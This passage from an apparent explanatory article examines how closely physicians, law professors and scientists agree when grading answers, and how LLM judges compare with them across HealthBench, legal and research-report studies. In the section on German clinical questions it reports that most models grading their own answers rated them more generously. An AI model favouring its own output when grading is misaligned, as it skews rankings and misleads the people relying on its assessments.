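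The difference matters to anyone paying for labels, because averaging more verdicts per case reduces inconsistency but does not resolve persistent disagreement about what a good answer contains.

### Borderline answers and missing information

Physicians disagreed least about answers that nearly everyone thought were good. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases among answers with a pass rate above 94%, compared with 38.5% among answers with a pass rate below half. The fitted curve is an inverted U, with more disagreement about middling answers than about very good or very bad ones. The two percentages clearly show agreement only on good answers, because the group below half includes both middling and terrible answers.

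Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians who passed it, and physicians can't have disagreed about an answer they all passed. When the researchers left each case's own verdicts out of the quality measure, the share of variation it explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. The remaining effect was small but statistically clear.

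A better test uses labels that physicians assigned to the questions in a separate exercise. They sorted the questions by whether the uncertainty came from missing information, such as a patient's age or the meaning of an ambiguous phrase, or from medicine having no settled answer.

| Type of question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
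| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the share of cases with a split divided by the share without one. They are 0.15 for questions with no uncertainty and 0.39, about two and a half times as high, for questions with missing information. The odds are the same for questions with true medical uncertainty as for questions with no uncertainty.

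Physicians who know that the evidence is mixed can still agree that a good answer should admit it. They may disagree more when a question leaves out information. If a parent asks about a child's dose without giving the child's weight, one physician may accept a reply that assumes a typical weight while another with the same medical knowledge marks it down for not asking.

The evidence for this explanation has limits. The odds ratios match the raw percentages in the table, so the analysis did not adjust for anything else, and the groups may have had different criteria. The average rate of splits across the three groups is 19.2%, the same as the rate for HealthBench's questions about hedging, so the comparison apparently covers only that part of the benchmark. A second set of labels supports the finding, with physicians splitting on 35.3% of cases where the question lacked enough context and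 25.8% where it had enough. The uncertainty labels explain about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split, so rewriting every vague question would leave most of the disagreement.

Nothing else the researchers tried reliably predicted when physicians would disagree. The length of the answer, the wording of the criterion and a numerical summary of the whole text all did little or no better than guessing, so a developer could not use them to send only the contested cases to a second physician.

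### Does the right specialty help?

Borgohain and Mariathas found no evidence that physicians judge answers better in their own specialty, as when a cardiologist grades an answer about heart rhythm. When a physician graded a case in their own specialty, the odds of disagreement between graders were about 1% higher, which is well within chance (p = 0.40).

The researchers call the test underpowered because HealthBench identifies its physicians only by anonymous numbers, which meant they had to guess each physician's specialty. A language model assigned every question to one of 26 specialties, and the researchers gave each physician the most common specialty among the other cases that physician had graded. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases fell into that specialty. Family medicine and internal medicine made up 41% of all questions, so a surgeon who received many general questions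 could easily be labelled a family doctor.

Errors in the labels make any real effect look smaller. Suppose that matching the specialty truly changes the rate of splits by 6 points, but that only half of the cases labelled as matches, and a quarter of those labelled as mismatches, are real matches. The two groups then differ by a quarter of the true effect, or 1.5 points.

The deeper problem, even with perfect labels, is that the test measures disagreement, not accuracy. If an ophthalmologist notices that an answer about eye drops is dangerous and a family doctor passes it, the data show a disagreement. If two family doctors had passed it, the data would show agreement and hide the error. Specialists could be much more accurate than generalists and still disagree with their colleagues just as often. Testing whether they are more accurate would require cases whose correct answers were established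 independently.

The criteria may also have given specialists little chance to use their specialist knowledge. Three language models classed about 70% of the criteria as normative, meaning that they concern what an answer ought to do, though the models disagreed with one another fairly often. For example, any physician can judge whether a reply sends a patient with chest pain to hospital.

HealthBench's physicians had to choose "met" or "not met", even if they felt unqualified to judge. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared two programs that simulate patients, and they could also call the programs "comparable". One of them, a gastroenterologist, did so in 22 of 41 scenarios, most of them outside gastroenterology. On the other 19 scenarios, the three physicians agreed much more often. This is only one physician, but it suggests that specialty may affect which cases physicians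 feel able to judge, an effect that a forced choice would hide.

### "As well as physicians agree with each other"

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1's verdicts matched physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians matched one another, so a model could grade the whole benchmark. But physicians don't agree very often, which makes this standard easier to reach than it sounds.

Raw agreement between physicians would not be a useful standard for graders, because a program that marked every criterion as met without reading the answer would do about as well. It would agree with a physician 77% of the time, and two physicians agree with each other 77.5% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses macro F1, which scores a grader separately on "met" and "not met" verdicts and averages the two scores. The F1 score for each verdict combines how often the physician agrees when the grader gives that verdict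 with how often the grader agrees when the physician gives it. The table applies HealthBench's overall pass rate and rate of physician disagreement to three graders.

| Grader compared with one physician | Raw agreement | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks everything as met | 77% | 0.44 |
| Marks 77% as met at random | 65% | 0.50 |
| Another physician | 77.5% | 0.68 |

Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians' scores for agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, so by this rough comparison it agrees with physicians about as well as another physician would.

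The interpretation of that level of agreement depends on whether the cases have right answers. Suppose they do, and each physician finds the right one 87% of the time, with independent errors. Two physicians would then agree on about 77% of cases, as they do in HealthBench, while a perfect grader would agree with a physician 87% of the time. A model that agrees with physicians 77% of the time is therefore about as accurate as one physician. Under these assumptions, the physicians' splits do cap the achievable F1, as Borgohain and Mariathas say, but the cap is above the level at which physicians agree with each other, so GPT-4.1 had room to improve.

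The calculation assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the physicians', since shared errors would raise agreement without raising accuracy. Any quirk in GPT-4.1's grading also affects every model's score, whereas the 186 physicians' quirks partly cancel out.

Some borderline cases may have no right verdict, only differing preferences among physicians. In those cases, a model that agrees with the physician who graded the answer is no more correct than one that agrees with a colleague who would have graded it differently. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest keeping all the verdicts on each case, so that developers can tell an answer that every physician rejected from one that half of them accepted.

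### Two clinical studies from 2026

Physicians agree more when they have a reference answer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five language models answered each question, and ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect with the flashcard's answer on the screen. All ten marked the same 200 questions, and the average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.61. That is much higher than the 0.36 in HealthBench, but still far from perfect agreement for a task that consists of comparing a short answer with the printed one.

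Philipp and colleagues then compared each physician with the consensus of the others and found an average kappa of 0.709. The best LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694. Physicians agreed more with the consensus than with each other in pairs because a consensus varies less than one physician's grades.

An LLM judge can match physicians overall and still favour particular models. Four of the five models that graded their own answers rated them more generously than judges from other model families did. This error would not average out in a ranking of models. The physicians could abstain when a question was outside their expertise, and did so more often on questions they found difficult. Seven of the nine LLM judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers.

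Experts' local knowledge made a visible difference in evaluating a chatbot that answers pregnancy questions in India. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early LLM judge agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. The judge marked down answers that admitted uncertainty, rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and treated advice from Indian guidelines as wrong. The team improved the judge by giving it the guideline passages and telling it to check claims against them instead of relying on its own knowledge.

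Three medical professionals then rated 59 of the chatbot's answers on a three-point scale. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a large difference in scores more than a small one.

| What they rated | Experts with one another | Final LLM judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Fit to the local context | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Quality of communication | 0.14 | 0.045 |

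By one measure, the judge's correctness scores were clearly further from the experts' scores than the experts' scores were from one another. By another measure, the judge did slightly better than the experts. Its score was within half a point of the experts' average on 81% of answers, while an expert's score was that close to the other experts' average on 78%. Most answers earned nearly the top score, so almost any rater who gave high scores would come close to the average. A claim that a model agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other can therefore depend on which measure the researchers choose.

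Changing the material being judged can affect agreement more than changing the measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found kappas between LLM judges and experts from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies. But when researchers altered the concepts in a medical concept validation task, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24.

### Rating whole answers or single sentences

If physicians disagree because of missing context and vague standards, a better-designed task might help them agree. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested having physicians rate individual sentences instead of whole answers. They took 100 questions from real patients on a health app, each with one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. They hired six physicians through the freelance site Upwork, and three of them rated each answer. In some rounds the physicians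 rated whole answers, and in others they rated up to six highlighted sentences from each. The researchers randomised the order of the questions and alternated the two formats so that fatigue and practice would not favour either format.

The physicians judged whether each answer agreed with current medical knowledge (correctness), addressed the patient's question (relevance), and mentioned dangers and contraindications (risk disclosure).

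| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Risk disclosure | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The sentence-level figures use a three-point scale. Bologna and colleagues also combined the sentence ratings into one yes-or-no verdict per answer, and an answer with any incorrect sentence failed on correctness. Agreement was then 0.88 for correctness, 0.29 for relevance and 0.27 for risk disclosure. On this measure, the gain on correctness remains, but the gain on risk disclosure nearly disappears.

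These figures are not comparable with HealthBench's 0.36 because Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters who guess would choose every category equally often. With two categories, 77.5% agreement gives a kappa of 0.55.

Randolph's kappa also makes the gain on correctness harder to interpret. Physicians judged nearly every sentence correct, with average ratings of 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians' answers. If two physicians marked 95% of sentences correct and 5% incorrect at random, without reading them, they would agree 90.5% of the time, and Randolph's kappa would be 0.86. Some of the agreement on single sentences could come from physicians marking almost everything correct. Planting errors in the sentences would show whether physicians also catch more errors.

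The loss on relevance is easier to interpret, because a rater can tell whether a sentence on the side effects of ibuprofen matters only by reading the rest of the answer. Risk disclosure is difficult to rate for a different reason. The rater has to notice that a warning is missing, and no highlighted sentence contains it. Physicians disagreed about risk disclosure in both formats. Noticing what an answer has left out is one of the main things a medical education should teach, so this low agreement suggests that physicians differ on what an answer should include.

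The sentence format took about twice as long, 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating a whole answer, and the results correlated strongly with those from rating six sentences.

Physicians also rated other physicians' answers differently depending on the format. When they judged whole answers, they gave physician-written ones 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they judged sentence by sentence, the physician-written answers scored 0.99, the highest of the three. The physicians' answers were shorter, averaging 106 tokens (word fragments) compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook longer answers for more substantial ones, even though the instructions defined correctness as agreement with medical knowledge. The physician-written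 answers scored lowest on relevance in both formats.

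## Law professors comparing AI answers with their colleagues' answers

Many legal questions, unlike some medical ones, can't be settled by looking up the answer, because opposite answers can both be well argued. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, therefore asked professors which of two answers they would rather give a student. The professors chose the AI's answer over a colleague's about three times in four, without knowing who had written which.

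The team invited all sixty professors who had taught first-year contract law from a particular casebook in the previous four years. Sixteen, from fourteen American law schools, took part. Each submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class, and the team picked forty, ten each on what a case or statute says, what a doctrine means, how the law applies to invented facts (hypotheticals), and why a rule exists (policy questions). Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had submitted. The team told them to write for no more than three minutes and avoid research.

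Two AI systems answered the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models in August 2025, relied on its training. NotebookLM, a Google tool that runs largely on the same model, could draw on the casebook. The prompts asked both for answers of 50 to 108 words, the range in which the middle half of the professors' sample answers fell, and allowed up to 155 words if nuance required it.

The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of unlabelled answers, never including their own. Each pair contained an AI answer and either a professor's answer or another AI answer, and the judges had to choose one. They could also flag an answer as poor enough to harm a student's learning. The judges appear to be co-authors, since the paper has sixteen authors from fourteen law schools outside Stanford, where the team is based. If so, they would have known the purpose of the study but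 not the source of any answer.

| Author of the answers | Win rate, AI against professors | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.92% | 3.41% |
| NotebookLM | 74.75% | 3.64% |
| All professors | 24.67% | 12.06% |
| Lowest and highest professor | 2.96% and 51.15% | 1.00% and 39.75% |

The two AI systems won 75.33% of the time on average, and judges flagged 3.53% of their answers. Every judge preferred the AI answers in at least 56% of comparisons. Gemini's win rate varied little by question type, from 74% on hypotheticals to 77% on cases and statutes. Fourteen of the professors' 153 answers were on subjects they didn't teach or had to look up, and excluding them barely changed the results.

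The harm figures average the judges' opinions. If eight judges saw an answer and two flagged it, it counts as 25% harmful. If an answer misstates a rule so smoothly that no judge notices, it counts as harmless. The professors' answers averaged 12%, but individual professors varied widely, and the one whose answers were flagged least did better than either AI system.

Judges had little time to notice such things. In trial runs, a comparison took about 45 seconds, roughly the time needed to read two 90-word answers at 240 words a minute. The pairs were grouped by question, so a judge might already have read one of the answers, but nobody could look up much case law at that pace. Kahneman and Klein's warnings about first impressions apply to such quick judgments, even by people who have taught the subject for years.

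### How much of the advantage is style

Salinas and colleagues tested whether the professors were responding to the writing rather than the law. They measured seven features of each answer from its words and syntax alone, then fitted a formula that predicts the winner from the differences between two answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁d₁ + … + b₇d₇))

Each d is the difference between A and B on one feature, in standard deviations, and each b is the weight that best fits the judges' choices.

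| Feature | Weight | Odds of winning if the answer has one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.634 | 1.9 times as high |
| Pedagogical support (questions to the student, step-by-step guidance) | −0.371 | 0.7 times as high |
| Ease of reading | −0.262 | 0.8 times as high |
| Confident tone, legal references, nuance, structure | −0.058 to 0.060 | No clear effect |

The professors tended to choose longer answers that were harder to read and asked the student fewer questions, although their instructions told them to consider clarity and usefulness for teaching. A formula using only these features predicted how often the AI should beat a professor. The AI won more often than predicted, and the gap was largest in the comparisons where these features favoured it least. Salinas and colleagues infer that the rest of its advantage plausibly comes from content.

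The regression shows only that these seven measurements don't explain the whole advantage. It can't account for features nobody measured, such as a well-written opening sentence, and it underestimates the effect of features measured badly. Suppose the AI won three in four comparisons purely because its prose was more polished, but half the variation in the measure of polish was noise. The regression would find about half of the true effect and predict a win rate of about 63%, and the remaining 12 points could be mistaken for an effect of content.

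Adjusting for length can also hide a real difference in legal quality, because a longer answer has room for an exception that a shorter one leaves out. An experiment could separate length from quality more convincingly. A model could rewrite each professor's answer in smoother prose of the same length, a contracts specialist could confirm that the legal content had not changed, and the judges could then compare the answers again.

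Salinas and colleagues also tested whether the best professors see flaws in the AI's answers that the average professor misses. They measured each professor's ability by the win rate of the professor's own answers and found that abler judges were no harder on the AI. But with sixteen judges, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. The measure is also indirect, because writing a good answer in three minutes is a different skill from finding the mistake in someone else's. It also favors professors who write at length.

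### Is there a shared professional standard?

In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, co-author Sarath Sanga says the study tested whether AI could meet the "latent professional standard" that lawyers apply to one another's arguments, and found that it could. This main claim goes beyond win rates because it requires the judges to share a standard, not just a liking for AI answers.

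To test this, Salinas and colleagues took the comparisons of Gemini with a professor that at least two judges had seen, and counted how often two judges chose the same answer. They compared this with a minimum, which they describe as the agreement to expect if judges merely followed private leanings. If p is the share of judges who preferred the AI's answer, the minimum is

minimum agreement = |1 − 2p|

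At p = 0.75, this gives 0.50. Observed agreement was about 0.77 on policy questions, 0.68 on cases and statutes, and 0.65 on doctrine and hypotheticals. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the judges shared a standard.

But two judges who each prefer the AI's answer 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of the pairs (0.75² + 0.25²), not 50%, if they chose independently. They would agree on only 50% if they never chose the professor's answer to the same question. Cohen's kappa subtracts the 62.5% as chance agreement. The following comparison applies the same independence calculation to Gemini's win rates by question type.

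| Question type | Observed agreement | Agreement of independent judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
| Cases and statutes | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Hypotheticals | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Doctrine | 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.03 |

The professors' agreement is clearly higher than independent judges would reach only on the policy questions. There it is a little under 0.4 on the scale of Cohen's kappa, about the same as that of the HealthBench physicians. On the other three types it is 0.1 or less, and with ten questions of each type, values that small could be due to chance.

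The test has a second flaw. Supplementary Information G calculates both the agreement and its minimum for each pair of answers from the same votes, so the agreement can never fall below the minimum. The 2,918 comparisons covered 754 different pairs of answers, or about four judges per pair, so a panel of four is a fair example.

| Votes among four judges | Share of judge pairs who agree | Minimum |
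|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 to 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

Agreement exceeds the minimum only when the panel splits evenly, which is when the judges agree least. In general, the excess is twice the share of judge pairs in which both judges voted for the less popular answer. Four judges tossing coins would agree 50% of the time on average, while the minimum would average about 38%, so by this test they too would seem to share a standard.

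Other results in the paper are better evidence. If the judges had merely leaned towards the AI and otherwise chosen at random, every professor's win rate would have been close to 25%. Even if each professor's answers had appeared in only 50 comparisons, chance would have kept nearly all of the rates within 12 points of that figure, but they ranged from 3% to 51%. Judges were also more likely to choose a professor's answer when the other judges had rated it highly. The judges evidently shared some basis for preferring certain colleagues' answers, but it need not have been a professional standard. A shared liking for longer answers would have the same effect.

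Salinas and colleagues next used Llama-4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, to judge more AI systems than the professors had time to evaluate. They first checked how often it agreed with the majority of the professors, and it did so about as often as the professor who agreed with the majority most. A judge that always chose the AI's answer would also pass this check. If three professors vote independently and each prefers the AI's answer 75% of the time, the majority prefers it 84% of the time. That judge would then match the majority on 84% of the comparisons between an AI and a professor, while a fourth professor who also prefers the AI's answer 75% of the time would match it on 67%.

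In 42,652 comparisons, Maverick ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI system above the professors. Their lead over the professors could partly reflect a bias in Maverick toward text from language models, but the order of the AI systems may still be informative.

### What a preference can show

One of the policy questions asks why an offeror, legally the "master of the offer", cannot stipulate that silence counts as acceptance. No answer key could show which explanation is best, but experienced teachers know which explanations are defensible and which mislead beginners. A consistent preference among these teachers is therefore about the best evidence available.

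However, a preference ranks two answers without showing whether either is good. Suppose that the AI is right on a share a of the questions and the professors on a share b, and that judges always choose a right answer over a wrong one and toss a coin otherwise. If the two make their mistakes independently,

AI win rate = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

A win rate of 75% means that the AI is right 50 percentage points more often than the professors. The AI could be right 95% of the time and the professors 45%, or the AI 60% and the professors 10%. The harm flags rule out the lowest accuracy rates only if the judges can recognise harm.

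Many of the 40 questions could have had an answer key. The professors who submitted them labelled 24 as having a clear answer and ten as depending on a vague standard or lacking a clear rule. In one of the 24, a buyer backs out of a $35,000 purchase of an imported car, and the dealer resells it for $30,000 after paying $500 to list it. Under the usual measure of damages, the dealer recovers the $5,000 shortfall plus the $500. Marking the answers to such questions right or wrong would have shown how often the professors preferred a wrong answer.

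Another group of law professors did grade for accuracy and were far less impressed. According to TaxProf Blog's *Can AI Hold Office Hours?*, Lisa Larrimore Ouellette and three colleagues were concerned that students would rely on invented answers. *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Embed ChatGPT Into College Students' Lives* (2025) reports that they gave a patent law casebook to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked dozens of questions based on it. All three made "significant" legal errors that could be "harmful for learning". Leiter Reports' *Can AI hold office hours?* (2025), a brief post on a philosophy blog, says that half the answers were incomplete or wrong.

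Salinas and colleagues attribute such differences partly to newer models that reason before answering, and partly to what the graders were asked. Both results could be true of the same model, since an incomplete answer can still be better than one a colleague wrote in three minutes.

Short teaching answers are also a narrow sample of legal work. The team avoided niche subjects, and the professors judged the casebook sufficient to answer 29 of the 40 questions, so the models' training data probably included most of the material. The questions did not require finding out which facts a client had left out, checking whether a precedent was still good law, or drafting a clause that an opponent would later attack. Access to the casebook did not help NotebookLM, which won only 40% of its comparisons with Gemini, and 42% on questions that the casebook could answer.

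### Laypeople choosing between a lawyer's advice and a model's

Clients are worse placed than professors to judge legal answers, since most could not name the statute that governs their problem. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), later presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, studied UK residents. The researchers wrote 18 requests for advice on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions from an online forum. Three lawyers and ChatGPT-4o answered them in about a paragraph each. Participants saw nine answers from the lawyers and nine from ChatGPT, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

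| | AI's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyers', and the result held in a second group. When the source was shown, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the change came from higher ratings for the lawyers, which fits the leniency towards human authors in the experiment on news comments. But the evidence that showing the source matters is weak, with a p-value of 0.04 and a Bayes factor of about 1.6, which counts as only "anecdotal" support.

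A third group of 110 people tried to tell the two sources apart. Given one text from each, they would have identified the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

People preferred the AI's advice even though it was shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170. It was also harder to read, scoring 72 on a standard difficulty index against the lawyers' 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. The contracts professors also tended to prefer answers that were harder to read, though they may have had better reasons.

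In one of the traffic questions, a man's father had received a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law" after getting stuck on a speed bump and blocking the road. ChatGPT accepted the name and explained that the section prohibits unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer presumed that the notice referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to break an order in force for a particular road, such as a ban on waiting. If the lawyer is right, the father would be defending himself against the wrong charge if he followed ChatGPT's advice. Both answers recommend consulting a solicitor, but nothing in ChatGPT's wording would alert a layperson to the error.

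Schneiders and colleagues did not check the accuracy of any of the advice, so their results show what persuades people but not how often those people are wrong. The results also cannot show whether expertise changes the verdict, because the laypeople and the professors read different texts. A direct test would be to give the professors' pairs of contract answers to people with no legal training. If those people agreed with the professors as often as the professors agree with each other, the professors' expertise would be adding little to the verdicts.

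### Legal work with checkable answers

Practising lawyers have been compared with AI on questions that have an answer key. Vals AI, which publishes the GPQA Diamond scores, tested four AI products and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law for its legal research report, *VLAIR*. Accuracy made up half of the score, and an answer with any incorrect element did not count as accurate, however well it was written. One sample question in Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* is how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance.

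The lawyers had far better conditions than the contracts professors. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), a US law firm supplied people experienced in client research, who received the same instructions as the AI products and worked without generative AI. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI products still matched or beat them on accuracy. The four products, including ChatGPT, scored within four points of one another, so the specialised legal products had no great advantage. The lawyers did better where an issue needed deeper nuance, according to Scott's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025). At least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results, so the published scores may overstate how well AI products perform as a group.

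In this study, and in an earlier one described in Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, lawyers supplied the answers used as a baseline for AI. In the earlier study, Vals AI scored the answers with an automatic system that ran without information about their source. The results measure how well lawyers research a question, not how well they grade someone else's research. Having lawyers grade the AI products' answers without seeing the answer key would show how many wrong answers they accept.

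AI models score much lower on long assignments. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released a benchmark in May 2026 with over 1,200 tasks from 24 areas of practice and 75,000 criteria written by experts. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that the leading models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion, and each task has about 62. A model that met each criterion 96% of the time, independently, would complete about 8% of the tasks. A professor comparing two short answers could find that model excellent, but a law firm would still have to find the two or three faults in a typical piece of its work.

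## Scientists judging research reports inside and just outside their specialty

The contracts professors all taught the subject they judged, but two people with doctorates in the same science may have less expertise in common. An expert in computer security, for example, can follow a report on machine translation without knowing which papers it should mention. Researchers could not tell from the HealthBench data how much this difference matters, because they had to guess each physician's specialty. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, tested the effect of this difference directly in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*.

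The researchers used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real users' questions about computer science. The answers came from tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit, which search the literature and write long reports with citations. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on four metrics and averages the scores. The researchers had human annotators judge the same qualities.

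| Metric | What the LLM judge measures | What the annotators did |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | Share of the points on a model-written checklist that the report covers | Rated from 1 to 5 whether the report covered everything they expected |
| Answer relevance | Share of paragraphs that address the question | Ticked the passages that did not |
| Citation precision | Share of citations that support the claim they follow | Counted the supporting citations for five to eight central claims |
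| Citation recall | Share of claims that their citations fully support | Marked whether the citations fully or partly supported those claims |

There were five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. They worked in three settings:

- **Random assignment.** Annotators received questions at random, read three reports on each and ranked them by overall preference, with ties allowed. Each ranking yields three pairwise comparisons. Two annotators judged each of the 600 pairs.
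- **Near-expert.** The four computer scientists sorted unused questions into those within, near and outside their expertise. Each then judged reports on five questions from the first two groups, metric by metric, which gave 60 comparisons.
- **Deep expert.** All five annotators wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports on those. This gave 75 comparisons.

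The "near-expert" label is loose, because the researchers prioritized questions that annotators had said were within their expertise. For some questions, annotators may have known about as much in one setting as in the other.

### How often the annotators agreed

With random assignment, two annotators gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. They could choose either report or a tie, so two people guessing at random, with the same rate for each verdict, would agree on at least a third of pairs. Cohen's kappa is therefore at most about 0.33, close to the HealthBench physicians' 0.36.

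Hwang and colleagues add that agreement rises to 82.9% if a pair earns half credit when one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. Half credit can't produce that figure, because giving it to all of the remaining 45.0% of pairs would bring the total to only 77.5%. Full credit could, and in that case the annotators differed over a tie on 27.9% of pairs and picked opposite winners on 17.1%. Much of the disagreement would then be about whether a difference was big enough to matter.

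The choice of tools also affects agreement. When the researchers kept only the tools that annotators had ranked first and last, the annotators agreed on 73.1% of pairs, compared with 55.3% for the two best tools. An agreement rate from a study of very unequal systems is therefore weak evidence of how well the same people would separate two good ones.

Annotators also weighed the criteria differently. One annotator's overall preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. In the near-expert setting, the judge agreed with annotators more often on a narrower question. Its scores for answer recall matched their overall preferences on 25% of pairs and their coverage ratings on 58%.

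### What changed with deeper expertise

The table shows how often the annotators' ratings favoured the same report as the judge's scores, or both called a tie.

| Metric | Near-experts (60 comparisons) | Deep experts (75 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four metrics | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
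| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the LLM judge can stand in for a near-expert but not for a deep expert. They suggest that deep experts, who know the literature, have more specific expectations of how well a citation should support a claim.

The samples are too small to support that conclusion alone. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error of the difference between the settings would be about 8 points for the overall score and 9 for relevance, so chance could easily produce gaps of 8 and 11 points. The true uncertainty is larger because each set of three comparisons comes from the same three reports. The gain on relevance also disappears when agreement is measured by Kendall's tau, which was 0.26 for near-experts and 0.23 for deep experts. The extra agreement may have come from more pairs that both the annotator and the judge called a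 tie.

The two settings differed in more than expertise. The mathematician took part only in the deep-expert setting, and for that setting the researchers had lost access to Elicit and replaced it with Falcon. Elicit had been the main source of conflict in the random-assignment setting, where the judge ranked it second and the annotators ranked it fifth, so dropping it should, if anything, have raised agreement. The overall score fell anyway, which makes the fall a little more convincing.

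The deep experts had also written the questions, so they knew what they had meant and which paragraphs were off the point. Someone else with equal knowledge of the subject might not. To separate the effect of writing a question from that of knowing the subject, two specialists on the same topic could each judge reports on the other's questions.

Nobody established independently which verdicts were right, so a fall in agreement with the judge doesn't show whose verdicts got better or worse. As in the HealthBench calculation, more accurate raters should agree with the judge more often if the judge is usually right and its errors are unrelated to theirs. If the fall is real, either the near-experts shared some of the judge's mistakes, or the deep experts applied standards that the judge doesn't. A developer would want the deep experts' verdicts in the first case, but might not in the second.

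### Giving way to the judge's explanation

Hwang and colleagues then asked the annotators to review their disagreements with the judge about which passages were relevant. The review covered the ten questions with the most disagreement from each setting, which together contained 151 disputed passages. The annotators saw the judge's reasoning where it was available and could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective.

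In both settings, the five scientists kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. They switched to the judge's verdict more often as near-experts and called the difference subjective more often as deep experts. The difference between the settings is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treats the 151 decisions as independent, although the same five people made them.

This is the study's best evidence that depth of knowledge changes how people judge, but it leaves unclear how accurate those judgments are. A near-expert who reads that a paragraph on an unfamiliar technique is relevant to the question may have learned something true. But participants in persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues also changed their minds after reading a model's explanation, and many of them gave up a correct answer.

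Checking citations is a firmer test, because evaluators can see the evidence. In a follow-up, 15 researchers in AI and language processing checked 80 claims against excerpts from the cited sources, and this time the judge assessed the same claims as the researchers. The researchers and the judge agreed on whether the sources fully supported the claim in 69% of cases. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher had not. If the researchers were right, the judge wrongly accepted about a quarter of all the claims. The researchers often found Elicit's claims confusing, and agreement rose to 75% without them, so the reports were partly responsible for the disagreement.

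### Checking answers against a list of claims

A second measurement of expert agreement comes from Redpine, a Swedish company that sells access to scientific literature for use by AI systems. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Redpine employees Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) tested the company's product on 179 biomedical questions. Language models wrote the questions from published papers, each with an answer key of two to four claims that a good answer must state. Three experts with doctoral-level training reviewed 180 questions in their own fields. They left 125 unchanged, reworded 40, had 14 answer keys changed and rejected one question.

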